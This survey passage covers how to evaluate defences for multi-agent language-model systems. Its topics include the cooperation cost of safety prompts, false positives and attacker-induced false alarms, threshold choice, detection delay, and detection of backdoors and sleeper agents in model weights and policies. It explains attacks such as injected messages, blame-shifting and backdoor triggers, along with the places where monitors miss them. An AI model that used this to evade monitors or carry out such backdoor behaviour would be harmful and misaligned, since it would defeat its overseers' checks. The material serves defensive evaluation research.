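A defence can also impair agents without stopping them. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemical laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents began their normal work, an attacker sent one of them a message designed to make the group mix explosive chemicals. The researchers ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence, and defined robustness as the share that ended without an explosion.

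The study tested two types of defence, each in a passive and an active version. Safety instructions told the agents to beware of suspicious messages. "Vaccines" were false memories in which the agent had already received a malicious request and handled it safely. The passive versions encouraged agents to be wary or refuse, while the active ones also encouraged them to stop the attack from spreading.

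A separate experiment without an attacker measured cooperation, the share of harmless but unusual instructions that agents followed, as judged by GPT-4o. The researchers gave six such instructions to 30 agents with realistic message histories.

| Defence | Robustness, average | Cooperation, average | Robustness, GPT-4o (August 2024) | Cooperation, GPT-4o (August 2024) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% | 80.6% | 91.7% |
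| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% | 100% | 26.1% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Passive vaccines | 83.3% | 87.5% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Active vaccines | 90.0% | 87.6% | 94.4% | 92.2% |

Active instructions and active vaccines give almost equal robustness, but the instructions reduced cooperation by 26 points on average, while the vaccines didn't reduce it at all. The security tax is therefore avoidable, at least in this laboratory. With GPT-3.5, safety instructions lowered both robustness and cooperation.

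These defences don't use a detector. Every agent receives the instruction or false memory, as if a detector had flagged them all. If a detector with a false positive rate of 5% decided which agents received the passive instructions, average cooperation among benign agents would fall by only about 1.7 points instead of 35. (This assumes that the instructions affect wrongly flagged agents as much as the others.)

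The cooperation measure covers only whether agents follow odd requests, which is one part of working together. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that it may not correlate well with how efficiently a team works. Some reluctance to follow strange instructions may also be desirable. A better test would measure how much of the laboratory's real work the agents finish when no attacker is present.

### How wrongful isolation can change a vote

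Many multi-agent systems choose an answer by majority vote, and isolating an agent removes its vote. Suppose three benign agents vote for the right answer and two compromised agents vote for the same wrong one:

| Agents isolated | Right votes | Wrong votes | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | Right |
| One benign | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| One benign and one compromised | 2 | 1 | Right |
| Two benign | 1 | 2 | Wrong |

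Suppose a group decides by majority vote, and the defence removes every voter the detector flags. With b benign and c compromised voters, the right answer wins only if b − FP > c − TP, where FP and TP are the numbers of benign and compromised voters removed. If there are three benign and two compromised voters and the detector catches neither attacker, one false positive leaves a 2–2 tie and the benign voters lose their majority.

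How often the vote still comes out right depends on the detector. If verdicts are independent and a tie counts as a failure, the vote comes out right 99.7% of the time with the detector in the running example, but only 53% of the time at G-Safeguard's asynchronous averages. Without any defence, it would have come out right every time. However, the example leaves out the possibility that attackers persuade other agents to change their votes, and preventing this is a good reason to isolate attackers early.

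Benign agents may also help other agents recover from an attack. Hu and colleagues suggest that agents in their recommender system corrected contaminated memories partly through later exchanges with benign agents. If so, wrongly isolating a benign agent removes some of that help as well as the agent's own work.

### Attackers who provoke false alarms

An attacker who knows that the defence isolates flagged agents might try to get a benign agent flagged. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrates this kind of attack on the filters that screen requests to language models. Attackers can use adversarial prompts or poisoned training to make these filters reject legitimate requests, which denies users the service.

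For agents, the evidence is less direct. *GroupGuard* (2026) describes an attack called targeted suppression, in which colluding agents repeatedly criticise one benign agent, whether or not it is right, to destroy its credibility. A detector that relies on other agents' opinions could flag the victim as an attacker. INFA-Guard's detector counts contact with suspected attackers as evidence against an agent, so an attacker might also be able to cast suspicion on benign agents by communicating with them.

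Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, tested an attack that shifts blame to a benign agent. In their systems, each agent does part of a task and passes on the rest. A malicious agent can instruct a benign one to return a wrong answer to the user, so that a detector that blames the source of the answer will flag the benign agent. To counter this, Laws and colleagues use cryptography to record every action so that no agent can later deny what it did, and an auditor traces the attack through the record. In their tests, the auditor detected 98% of the attacks and attributed them to the right agent.

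To test whether attackers can get benign agents isolated, an evaluator can have them target particular benign agents and report the false positive rate on those agents separately. An average over all benign agents would hide the problem. If attackers got one benign agent in a hundred isolated every time, the overall rate would rise by only about one percentage point, but that agent could be the only one able to approve payments.

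### When to tolerate false positives

False positives are easiest to accept when the action is minor and the operator can undo it. A brief pause, an extra check or a mild correction barely disrupts a benign agent, whereas a missed attacker can go on to infect others. The defence may therefore use a lower threshold for these actions than for isolation.

Even isolating a wrongly flagged agent can be worthwhile when the group can spare it. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025) tested a defence against attackers who knew how it scored agents. The defence became noticeably worse at identifying the attackers, but the group's answers were only slightly less accurate. According to the paper, this was because the defence still isolated agents that were vulnerable to the attack. Some of these agents may have been infected, and a different labelling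 rule would then count them as true positives.

The argument is much weaker when an agent has a role that no other agent can fill, when a reset erases unsaved memory, or when a vote is close. In these cases, a high false positive rate can do as much damage as the attack. Attacks may also be rare, which makes this worse because the defence still disrupts benign agents every day.

The right response to an alarm also depends on the harm an attacker could do before the defence acts. If an agent is about to make a payment that the bank can't reverse, a weak alarm may justify holding the payment for a few minutes. It wouldn't justify erasing the agent's memory, because the hold already prevents the loss and leaves time to investigate.

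A defence can therefore start with a reversible action and have a person decide whether to go further. In the running example, it would pause all 67 flagged agents. A reviewer who confirms 78% of real alarms and 20% of false ones would then isolate about 14 compromised and 10 benign agents. Without the reviewer, the defence would isolate 49 benign agents, but the reviewer would also send four compromised agents back to work.

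## Setting the threshold and measuring how early it fires

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more compromised agents but also flags more benign ones, so evaluators have to decide how many extra false alarms to accept for each additional compromised agent caught. They can set the threshold by weighing the harm from each type of error, capping the false positive rate, or flagging a fixed number of the most suspicious agents. The threshold also affects how early the alarm fires, and an alarm is of little use after the attacker has finished.

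### Minimising expected cost

Let C_M be the cost of missing a compromised agent, over and above the cost of catching it, and C_F the cost of a false alarm. With recall R, false positive rate f and prevalence π, the expected cost per agent is

C_M × π(1 − R) + C_F × (1 − π)f

Suppose the detector in the running example also has a strict setting, with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. Among the 1,000 agents, it misses 6 compromised agents and raises 4.9 false alarms on average. The usual setting, which is loose by comparison, misses 2 and raises 49. Moving from strict to loose therefore catches four more compromised agents and adds 44.1 false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than 44.1 / 4, or about 11, times as much as a false alarm. In general, the looser of two settings is better if

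C_M / C_F > (Δf / ΔR) × (1 − π) / π

where Δf and ΔR are the differences in false positive rate and recall between the two settings.

The next table gives the total cost for the 1,000 agents, counted in false alarms. It includes two policies that need no detector.

| Setting | Missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss equals 5 false alarms | If it equals 50 | If it equals 500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
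| Flag nobody | 20 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Strict | 6 | 4.9 | 34.9 | 304.9 | 3,004.9 |
| Loose | 2 | 49 | 59 | 149 | 1,049 |
| Flag everybody | 0 | 980 | 980 | 980 | 980 |

A rough estimate of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm is enough to choose a setting. The strict setting is the best of the four if a miss is between 0.35 and 11 times as bad as a false alarm, and the loose one is best if it is between 11 and about 465 times as bad.

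The choice of threshold can depend more on prevalence than on the relative harm of misses and false alarms. At 2% prevalence, the strict and loose settings break even when a miss is 11 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio falls to 2 at 10% prevalence and rises to 225 at 0.1%. An operator who considers a miss 20 to 200 times as bad as a false alarm should choose the loose setting at 2% prevalence and the strict one at 0.1%.

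The same reasoning works for a single agent. If the probability that it is compromised is p, flagging it is worthwhile when p × C_M exceeds (1 − p) × C_F, which means when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss costs 11 false alarms, the operator should flag any agent with more than a 1 in 12 chance of being compromised.

A detector's score usually isn't this probability, even if it lies between 0 and 1. If half the examples used to train a well-calibrated classifier came from compromised agents, a score of 0.5 means that the evidence is equally likely whether or not the agent is compromised. If only 2% of agents in use are compromised, an agent with that score therefore has a 2% chance of being compromised. To flag agents with more than a 1 in 12 chance, the operator would have to set the threshold at about 0.82. The common default of 0.5 is right only if false alarms and missed attacks are equally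 harmful and attacks are as frequent as in training.

The formula gives each of the defence's actions its own threshold. If wrongly holding a payment does 1/99 of the harm that a correct hold prevents, the defence should hold the payment at any probability of compromise above 1%. If wrongly erasing a memory does as much harm as a correct erasure prevents, the threshold is 50%. *Improving Intrusion Prevention Models* develops a dual-threshold design of this kind for systems that detect and block intrusions.

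The rule assumes that the harms from separate errors add up. That is doubtful for agents that work together, since one wrongful isolation may do no harm while a second changes the result of a vote.

### Capping the false positive rate

Operators often can't agree on how much harm a miss does, but they may know how many false alarms their reviewers can handle. An evaluator can then set a limit on the false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, choose the most sensitive threshold that stays within it, and report the recall at that threshold.

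*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) made an influential case for this measure in privacy research. A membership inference attack guesses whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Researchers had mostly judged such attacks by accuracy or AUROC, although low false positive rates were already a typical goal in many other areas of computer security.

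Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both are 50.05% accurate, but the second is practically useless. They found a similar problem in a real attack that assumes an example was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. It was right 60% of the time on a balanced test. Among the 1% of examples with the lowest error, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% its recall was zero.

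They recommend plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes to make very low false positive rates readable, and optionally adding the recall at one fixed rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. *LeakBoost* (2026), a newer membership inference attack, still follows this convention. It reports recall at low false positive rates and the area under that part of the curve, and treats the full AUROC as supplementary.

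Only part of this argument applies to compromised agents. A privacy attacker can succeed by identifying a few people with certainty, even if they miss everyone else, but a defender who finds only 0.1% of the compromised agents has failed, however certain those detections are. Defenders need a low false positive rate mainly because they run many checks, and even a small rate would produce many false alarms.

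Suppose a reviewer can spend two hours a day on false alarms and needs five minutes for each, so they can handle 24 a day. If the operator has 1,000 agents, nearly all benign, and checks each once an hour, the detector makes 24,000 checks a day. Its false positive rate can then be at most 24 / 24,000, or 0.1% per check. With one check per agent per day, the limit would be 2.4%. Five minutes may be too low an estimate if most alarms are false, since a high share of false alarms slowed the participants in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*.

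Setting a false positive budget implies a judgment about how much harm a miss does relative to a false alarm, even if nobody states it. In the running example, an operator who insists on a false positive rate of 0.5% when 5% is available is acting as if a miss did less harm than 11 false alarms.

To find the threshold, the evaluator ranks benign runs by score. With 1,000 runs and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. Measuring the false positive rate on the same 1,000 runs would then give 1% for any detector, however badly the threshold works elsewhere. The evaluator therefore has to set the threshold on one set of runs and score the detector on another. Fernandez Arias and colleagues did this by repeatedly setting a threshold on four fifths of their data and testing it on the remaining fifth. With a budget of 1%, the false positive rates on the test data were between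 1.0% and 1.7%. (The gap can be far larger if the agents' work changes, as a later section describes.)

A shared budget also makes it possible to compare detectors whose scores have different meanings. Fernandez Arias and colleagues used one to find out whether a detector needs to read the whole run so far or only the latest step. They tested this on their original attacks, in which poisoned tools return encrypted fragments of a program, and on a version in which they had rewritten the fragments as ordinary English words. The table gives recall at the 1% budget:

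| What the detector reads | Encrypted fragments | Fragments rewritten as words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Run so far, including text length | 99.3% | 65.2% |
| Run so far, without text length | 99.5% | 44.4% |
| Latest step, including text length | 100% | 77.8% |
| Latest step, without text length | 93.7% | 30.4% |

Encrypted text stands out so clearly that one step is enough to detect it. Earlier steps help only when the fragments look like ordinary words and the detector can't use their length.

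Reporting recall without a false positive rate would have been badly misleading here. At a threshold of 0.5, a detector trained on complete runs flagged 98.6% of the rewritten attacks without using length, compared with 44.4% in the table. The two detectors differ in training as well as threshold, but a reader who saw only the 98.6% would not know that recall might be so much lower at an acceptable false positive rate.

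### Flagging a fixed number of agents

The evaluator can also flag the k agents with the highest scores instead of setting a threshold. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with k = 3. Its detector converts each agent's answer into a list of numbers and combines it with those of the agent's neighbours and the whole group. Agents whose results differ more from the others' get higher scores. The defence then cuts the links of the three highest-scoring agents.

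Miao and colleagues give two reasons for flagging a fixed number of agents. Some detectors they compare assign high scores to nearly every agent, so a simple threshold could shut down all communication. Using the same number for every detector also prevents any one from gaining an advantage through a well-placed threshold. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which presents a rival detector, uses the same number, three, to keep the comparison fair.

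However, three is also the exact number of compromised agents in every BlindGuard test scenario. An operator wouldn't know that number. If c of N agents are compromised and c is less than k, the defence must flag at least k − c benign agents, which gives a false positive rate of at least

(k − c) / (N − c)

If c is greater than k, it must miss at least c − k compromised agents. The table shows the best possible results for ten agents when the defence always flags three:

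| Compromised agents | False positives | False positive rate | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3 | 30% | undefined |
| 1 | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 60% |

Even a detector that ranks agents perfectly would isolate 30% of a healthy group. When the number of agents isolated (k) equals the number compromised (c), one benign agent is isolated for every attacker missed, so precision and recall are equal and reporting both adds nothing.

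Miao and colleagues give the number of agents only for their scaling tests, which used groups of 20 and 50. Flagging three agents when no attacker is present would affect 15% of a group of 20 and 6% of a group of 50. BlindGuard follows the test setup of Wang and colleagues, who trained the detector for their own scaling test on groups of eight, where three agents would be 37.5% of the group.

BlindGuard's test without attackers shows how easily these false positives can go unnoticed. The group's accuracy was identical with and without the defence in seven of eight comparisons, and 1.7 points lower with it in the eighth. Yet if the defence flagged its usual three agents, it cut off three benign ones in every run. Accuracy barely changed because all the agents answer the same question and the final vote still includes those whose links the defence has cut. Losing three agents would probably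 have hurt a team of specialists more.

The method also depends on k being large enough. When Miao and colleagues flagged only two agents in a star-shaped network, attack success after three rounds was 27%, compared with 20% when they flagged three and 39% with no defence. They also tried a threshold of 0.5, which doesn't require knowing the number of attackers. In three of eight comparisons, attack success was five or six percentage points higher than with the top-three rule, and in the other five it was equal or about a point lower. So knowing the number of attackers in advance helps somewhat, but BlindGuard still works without it.

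If the list has a fixed number of places, an attacker could make one agent behave so strangely that it displaces a subtler accomplice. Miao and colleagues tested such a decoy and found that BlindGuard withstood it well. But their list had three places for three attackers, so the decoy couldn't displace an accomplice, and the test would have been harder with a fourth attacker.

Flagging a fixed number of agents each day suits a review queue better than automatic isolation. If a reviewer has time to examine 24 agents a day, flagging the 24 most suspicious is a good choice, and on a day without attacks it wastes only the reviewer's time.

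### Detection delay and the time left before harm

Recall counts an attack as caught whether the alarm comes at once or just before the end. For a detector that monitors agents as they work, an evaluation should also report the detection delay (the time from the compromise to the alarm) and the time left between the alarm and the harm. Both can be measured in minutes, steps or rounds of dialogue.

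False alarms need to be counted in the same unit as detections. Fernandez Arias and colleagues count each run once, and a run is flagged at the first step where the detector's score exceeds the threshold.

The table shows results for the 428 successful attacks. The runs last 14 steps on average. The first three rows are for a detector trained on complete runs, and the last is for one trained on partial runs, with its threshold set for a 1% budget.

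| Detector and threshold | Attacks flagged | Median step of first alarm | Median steps left | False alarms, runs without fragments | False alarms, all safe runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete runs, 0.5 | 99.1% | 8 | 5 | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Complete runs, 0.75 | 94.9% | 9 | 4 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Complete runs, 0.9 | 86.0% | 11 | 3 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Partial runs, 1% budget | 99.5% | 1 | 12 | 1.1% | 27.6% |

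Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts recall from 99.1% to 86.0% and delays the typical alarm by three steps. In return, false alarms over all safe runs fall by three quarters.

Training on partial runs makes the alarm fire at the first step, leaving a median of twelve steps, but it also causes many more false alarms in runs where the attack failed. The 1% budget applied only to runs without fragments, so it did not limit these false alarms, and an operator who stops every flagged run will have to deal with all of them.

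The twelve-step lead is also partly due to how early the attacks began. At least half of this detector's alarms on successful attacks came at the opening step, and only 0.9% came before the first fragment, so the first fragment must have arrived in the opening step in roughly half of these attacks or more. If an attack began at step ten of a 14-step run, no detector could react to it with twelve steps to spare. The delay between the first fragment and the alarm better indicates how the detector would handle attacks that start later. For the detector trained on complete runs, the median delay was six steps at a threshold of 0.5.

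A defender may not need twelve steps here. The attacker's program assembles only after the run has ended, and Fernandez Arias and colleagues assume that the defender can stop a run before its memory reaches the component that assembles the program. If the defence stops runs automatically, a single check after the final step would also be in time. At the same threshold, that check can't flag more benign runs than a series of checks that includes it. An early alarm is worth extra false positives if a person has to review it before the run ends, or if the attack does harm during the run.

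A detector with high recall can still fire late, as happened on the version with fragments rewritten as words. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector trained on complete runs flagged every attack when it could use text length, with a median delay of six steps. Without length, it flagged 98.6% of attacks, but the median delay rose to ten steps. It flagged only 22.3% of runs before the fourth and last fragment arrived, so more than three quarters of its alarms would have been too late if the program could have assembled itself at that moment.

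The most useful single figure is the share of all attacks that the detector flags before the harm occurs. Median detection delay is a poor substitute because it usually covers only the attacks the detector caught, so a detector could improve its median by missing the attacks it now catches late.

### Waiting for repeated alarms

An operator can also reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. Suppose the detector in the running example checks every agent once a round, and the defence acts only after two alarms in a row. If errors in different rounds are independent, two rounds of checks produce two alarms for 81% of compromised agents (0.9²) and 0.25% of benign ones (0.05²). The defence then acts on about 16 compromised agents and 2.5 benign ones. Both rates are better than those of the strict setting, which has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, but the defence acts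 one round later.

If the checks continue until the defence acts, the average number of checks needed for m alarms in a row is

(1 − qᵐ) / ((1 − q)qᵐ)

where q is the probability of an alarm at each check, 0.9 for a compromised agent and 0.05 for a benign one:

| Alarms in a row | Average checks before acting on a compromised agent | Average checks before acting on a benign agent |
|---:|---:|---:|
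| 1 | 1.1 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 420 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 8,420 |

If errors are independent, requiring a second alarm makes wrongful action 21 times rarer and takes 1.2 more checks on average. But a benign agent whose job looks suspicious may set off the alarm every time. Leong's memory-poisoning detector, for example, flagged every session in which an agent recalled a memory and then sent a message. For such an agent, a second alarm adds no information, and waiting for one gives real attackers more time.

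A delay of one round can do serious harm if the attack spreads. Wang and colleagues left a group of 65 agents undefended, and the share giving malicious or wrong answers rose from 10% before the agents communicated to 33% after one round and 45% after two. Waiting for a second alarm is even riskier when an attack needs only one action, because a backdoored agent that deletes a database when triggered may never set off another.

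The best length of time to wait after a signal before acting depends on how quickly harm accumulates as well as on the error rates. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) derives the optimal wait for systems in which few users are hackers, along with a simpler "myopic" rule for when the optimal policy is too difficult to implement. In simulations, the myopic rule behaved much like the optimal policy and did better than "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of signals.

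If a defence pauses the agent completely while it waits, a detector that relies on the agent's behaviour will get no new evidence. The defence can instead let the agent keep working but hold its outgoing messages and risky tool calls. This limits the harm and still lets the detector check what the agent tries to do next.

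## Scoring checks for backdoors before an agent is deployed

Developers can also look for a backdoor before an agent starts work, by inspecting the model that will choose its actions. The check produces one result for the whole model, so a missed backdoor will be in every agent that runs on it. If the check flags a clean model, the developer rejects or retrains it unnecessarily.

The inspector doesn't know the trigger, and ordinary test inputs will rarely activate the backdoor, so the check has to look for other traces. Detection delay no longer matters, because evaluators can hold back a flagged model while they investigate. Test sets also tend to be smaller, often only tens or hundreds of items, because each item is a separately trained model. With ten clean models, the lowest false positive rate above zero that an evaluator can measure is 10%.

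### Reading the weight change of a finetuned model

Many teams use a finetuned model, which is an existing model that a supplier has trained further. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested whether an LLM could find a backdoor in a finetuning update without running the model. A script compares the weights before and after finetuning and prints a one-page, 80-row summary of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the update affects most. GPT-6 Astra reads this page, six example tasks and a brief on what the update is supposed to change. It then estimates the probability that the update does anything else that matters for security, and an estimate above 50% counts as a flag.

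The main backdoor was in a small model that writes code. When a prompt contained a secret phrase, the model wrote code that sent web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". Bulut ran every update before the review and kept a backdoored one only if the trigger worked at least 95% of the time, which left 47 of the 48 backdoored updates. The LLM flagged 40 of these 47 and 7 of 320 clean updates, for a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 2.2%. It also described the change correctly in all 40 cases, so none of them was a lucky guess.

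Several controls tested what the verdicts depended on:

| Updates under review | Flagged |
|---|---:|
| Backdoored | 40 of 47 |
| Backdoored, without the rows that reveal the backdoor | 0 of 47 |
| Backdoored, without the same number of other rows | 41 of 47 |
| Backdoored, with a brief that permits the new address | 1 of 47 |
| Clean | 7 of 320 |
| Clean, trained on tasks that ask for ".invalid" addresses | 2 of 320 |
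| Clean, trained on such tasks together with the secret phrase | 3 of 320 |
| With a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable | 0 of 16 |

Removing rows shows that the LLM relied on the relevant evidence, and changing the brief shows that it considered the update's purpose. A supplier may have good reason to redirect requests, so flagging the same weights can be a true positive for one customer and a false positive for another.

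The two types of clean update with ".invalid" addresses contain the suspicious word in their training data as often as the backdoored updates do, but they have no hidden rule. They were meant to catch a reviewer that reacts to the word alone. Bulut points out that this control is weaker than it looks, because only 2 of the 736 pages from these updates list the word. The original model already wrote ".invalid" addresses when asked, so finetuning had little to change. The LLM reviewer therefore had almost no chance to make that mistake.

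The LLM may also add little to the page itself. A short script that looks for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, although it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones.

Evaluators also need a rule for undecided cases. Bulut cites an audit in which GPT-6 Astra could inspect and run the models. The auditor flagged one of 103 unaltered public models and gave no verdict on the other 102. If "no verdict" counts as a pass, the false positive rate is 1%, even though the auditor cleared none of them.

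### Precision and a second check

If one update in 1,000 is backdoored, 10,000 updates would include ten backdoored ones. Bulut's reviewer would catch eight or nine of them and raise about 219 false alarms, which gives a precision of 3.7%. A flag from the reviewer multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 39 (0.851 / 0.0219).

The burden of false alarms depends on the number of updates. A team that receives 20 updates a year would see a false alarm about once every two years and could investigate it thoroughly. A public model library that screened 100,000 updates would have to deal with almost 2,200 false alarms.

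If the developer acted only when both checks raised an alarm, a second check with the same error rates would raise precision to 60% and lower recall to 72%, provided its errors were independent of the first check's. But asking the same LLM again isn't an independent check. Bulut had 31 pages reviewed twice, and each page got the same verdict both times.

Bulut's "output comparison" uses different evidence and is more promising. It runs the original and the finetuned model on the six example tasks, without the trigger, and lists the tokens that the update makes at least twice as likely. Given these lists, the same LLM flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates and 1 of the 160 clean ones. If one in 1,000 updates were backdoored, this check on its own would have a precision of about 14%.

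The LLM flagged 39 of the 47 backdoored updates from both kinds of page. If false alarms on the two pages are independent, requiring both flags would wrongly flag about 1 in 7,300 clean updates and give a precision of 86%. If the clean update flagged from its outputs is also one of those flagged from their weights, the combined false positive rate is 1 in 160 and precision is only 12%. A test with 160 clean updates is far too small to confirm a rate of 1 in 7,300.

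### How TrojAI built its test sets

TrojAI was a research programme on detecting backdoors, which it called "trojans", run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 19,264 models, about half of which contain trojans. The models classify images, process text, play simple games or detect malicious software, and the largest are language models with up to nine billion parameters.

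For an image round, the evaluators inserted a trigger into some of the training images and changed those images' labels, so the model learned to misclassify any image with the trigger. They trained clean models for the same task without these changes. Where possible, they trained each model from scratch, because models finetuned from one source have similar weights, which makes a trojan easier to detect.

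The research teams developed their detectors on a labelled training set of models, then submitted software that NIST ran on a hidden test set and sometimes on a further holdout set. An image round in February 2021 had 1,007 training, 288 test and 288 holdout models. A language-model round in April 2024 had only 12 training and 12 test models.

The evaluators also tried to make sure that detectors found trojans rather than the effects of bad training. A clean but inaccurate model may consistently confuse two categories, which looks much like a trojan. They therefore released only models accurate enough on normal data. False positives still remained a problem throughout the programme.

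Some clean models had "natural trojans", shortcuts learned from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit some of these. Flagging such a model counts as a false positive under TrojAI's labels, although a developer might well want to know about the weakness.

### What cross-entropy adds to AUROC

TrojAI's detectors gave each model a probability of being trojaned, and the programme first ranked them by cross-entropy. If y is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the detector's probability, the cross-entropy for that model is

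−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The detector's score is the average over all the models, and lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% scores ln 2, or 0.693. *TOP* (2021), which presents a detector tested on TrojAI models, gives the programme's goal as half that, 0.347. A detector would reach this by assigning a probability of about 71% to the right answer every time.

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the models, whereas cross-entropy also penalises probabilities that are far from the truth. The table shows the difference for ten trojaned and ten clean models:

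| Probabilities for trojaned models | Probabilities for clean models | AUROC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| All 50% | All 50% | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| All 90% | All 10% | 1.00 | 0.105 |
| All 95% | All 90% | 1.00 | 1.177 |
| All 99% | Nine at 1%, one at 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.355 |
| All 95% | Nine at 5%, one at 95% | 0.95 | 0.199 |

The detector in the third row ranks the models perfectly, but with a threshold of 50% it would reject every clean model. This problem raises its cross-entropy but doesn't affect its AUROC. The fourth detector classifies 19 of 20 models correctly but misses TrojAI's goal because it is very confident in its one mistake.

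The last row shows the same detector after clipping, which limits its probabilities to between 5% and 95%. It meets the goal easily, although it is no better at telling trojaned models from clean ones. Reese and colleagues report that teams did use clipping and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, because early detectors were often right but badly calibrated. TrojAI therefore made AUROC its primary metric. Some papers continued to report both metrics, including *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024).

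The change suited a competition between detection methods, but a developer deciding whether to accept a single model still needs a threshold. Bulut describes a pilot in which an LLM compared backdoored and clean models in pairs and picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones. Choosing correctly from pairs is close to what AUROC measures, but a developer seldom has a clean version of the model for comparison.

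Even well-calibrated probabilities need adjusting for prevalence. A 90% probability that a model is trojaned, calibrated on a test set that is half trojaned, falls to about 0.9% where only one model in 1,000 is trojaned.

### Backdoored reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for successful actions. The resulting policy, which chooses the agent's actions, can contain a backdoor triggered by a sequence of another agent's moves. In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) studied such backdoors in simulated two-player games such as races and sumo wrestling. When the opponent makes the triggering moves, the backdoored agents typically fall over and lose.

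PolicyCleanse searches for the trigger by training an opponent to minimise the agent's rewards. The opponent acts for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game, and then stands still for 50 steps while the detector checks whether the agent fails. The search runs from many random starting conditions, and an agent counts as backdoored ("infected") if the search finds a trigger from at least one of them.

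Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 benign agents for each type of agent and game, and report 100% accuracy, which implies 100% recall and no false positives. They also report a "trigger detection success rate", which is the share of starting conditions from which the search for a trigger succeeds, not recall. This rate was as low as 11.6% for four-legged agents and 36.6% for humanoid ones. If attempts are independent, a search with an 11.6% success rate has a 99% chance of finding a trigger at least once in 40 attempts.

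False alarms would accumulate in the same way. If the search wrongly succeeded from one starting condition in 1,000, 500 attempts would flag 39% of benign agents. PolicyCleanse found no triggers in the benign agents, but the comparison is flawed. All the backdoored agents use a type of neural network with memory, while the benign agents use one only in sumo. In the other games, a detector could therefore separate the two groups perfectly by checking the network type.

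PolicyCleanse doesn't use that information directly, but the backdoored agents may also be easier to beat for reasons unrelated to the trigger. Guo and colleagues found that the backdoored sumo agents often fell over when the opponent made any unusual move. A fairer test would include benign agents with the same type of network and similar training.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained opponent with a tree search that tries sequences of moves and explores the most damaging ones further. The search found the trigger more than 99% of the time in a humanoid game. The control for false positives is a backdoored agent running without its trigger. This confirms that the agent behaves normally until something activates the backdoor, but it can't show how often the search would wrongly flag a clean agent. Measuring that would require running the search against clean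 agents, which may also have weaknesses that a determined opponent can find.

### Probes on models with implanted backdoors

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a probe on "sleeper agents". These are language models trained to behave normally when the prompt indicates that the year is 2023 and to follow a harmful policy when it indicates 2024. The probe identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

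That AUROC was measured on inputs to a model already known to have a backdoor, so it doesn't show how the probe would score a clean model. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't supply a triggered input, so the result is little help in deciding whether to deploy. The probe is better suited to monitoring a deployed model. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) takes that approach with reinforcement-learning agents and reports AUROCs above 0.90 on Atari games.

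Even for monitoring, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that combine activations with observable behaviour. One had an AUROC of 0.957, but its recall was only 64% at a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate below 5%. The researchers had set a minimum recall of 80% in advance.

An average AUROC can also hide which backdoors are hard to detect. Reese and colleagues report on probes that were trained with knowledge of the triggers to detect trojans in 40 language models. Using the best layer for each trojan, they found a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The result depended mainly on the training data. The mean was 0.998 when the attacker's text came directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later. All of these figures are somewhat optimistic because the best layer was selected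 by its test score.

### Whether implanted backdoors stand in for real ones

Evaluators implant backdoors themselves so that they know which models are compromised and can train clean models that are otherwise similar. The results are a reasonable guide to how well a detector will work against attackers who use the same methods and don't know about the detector. They are less useful for predicting performance against other attackers, partly because evaluators select backdoors that work well. In TrojAI's April 2024 round, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. A real attacker with many opportunities may accept a much lower success rate.

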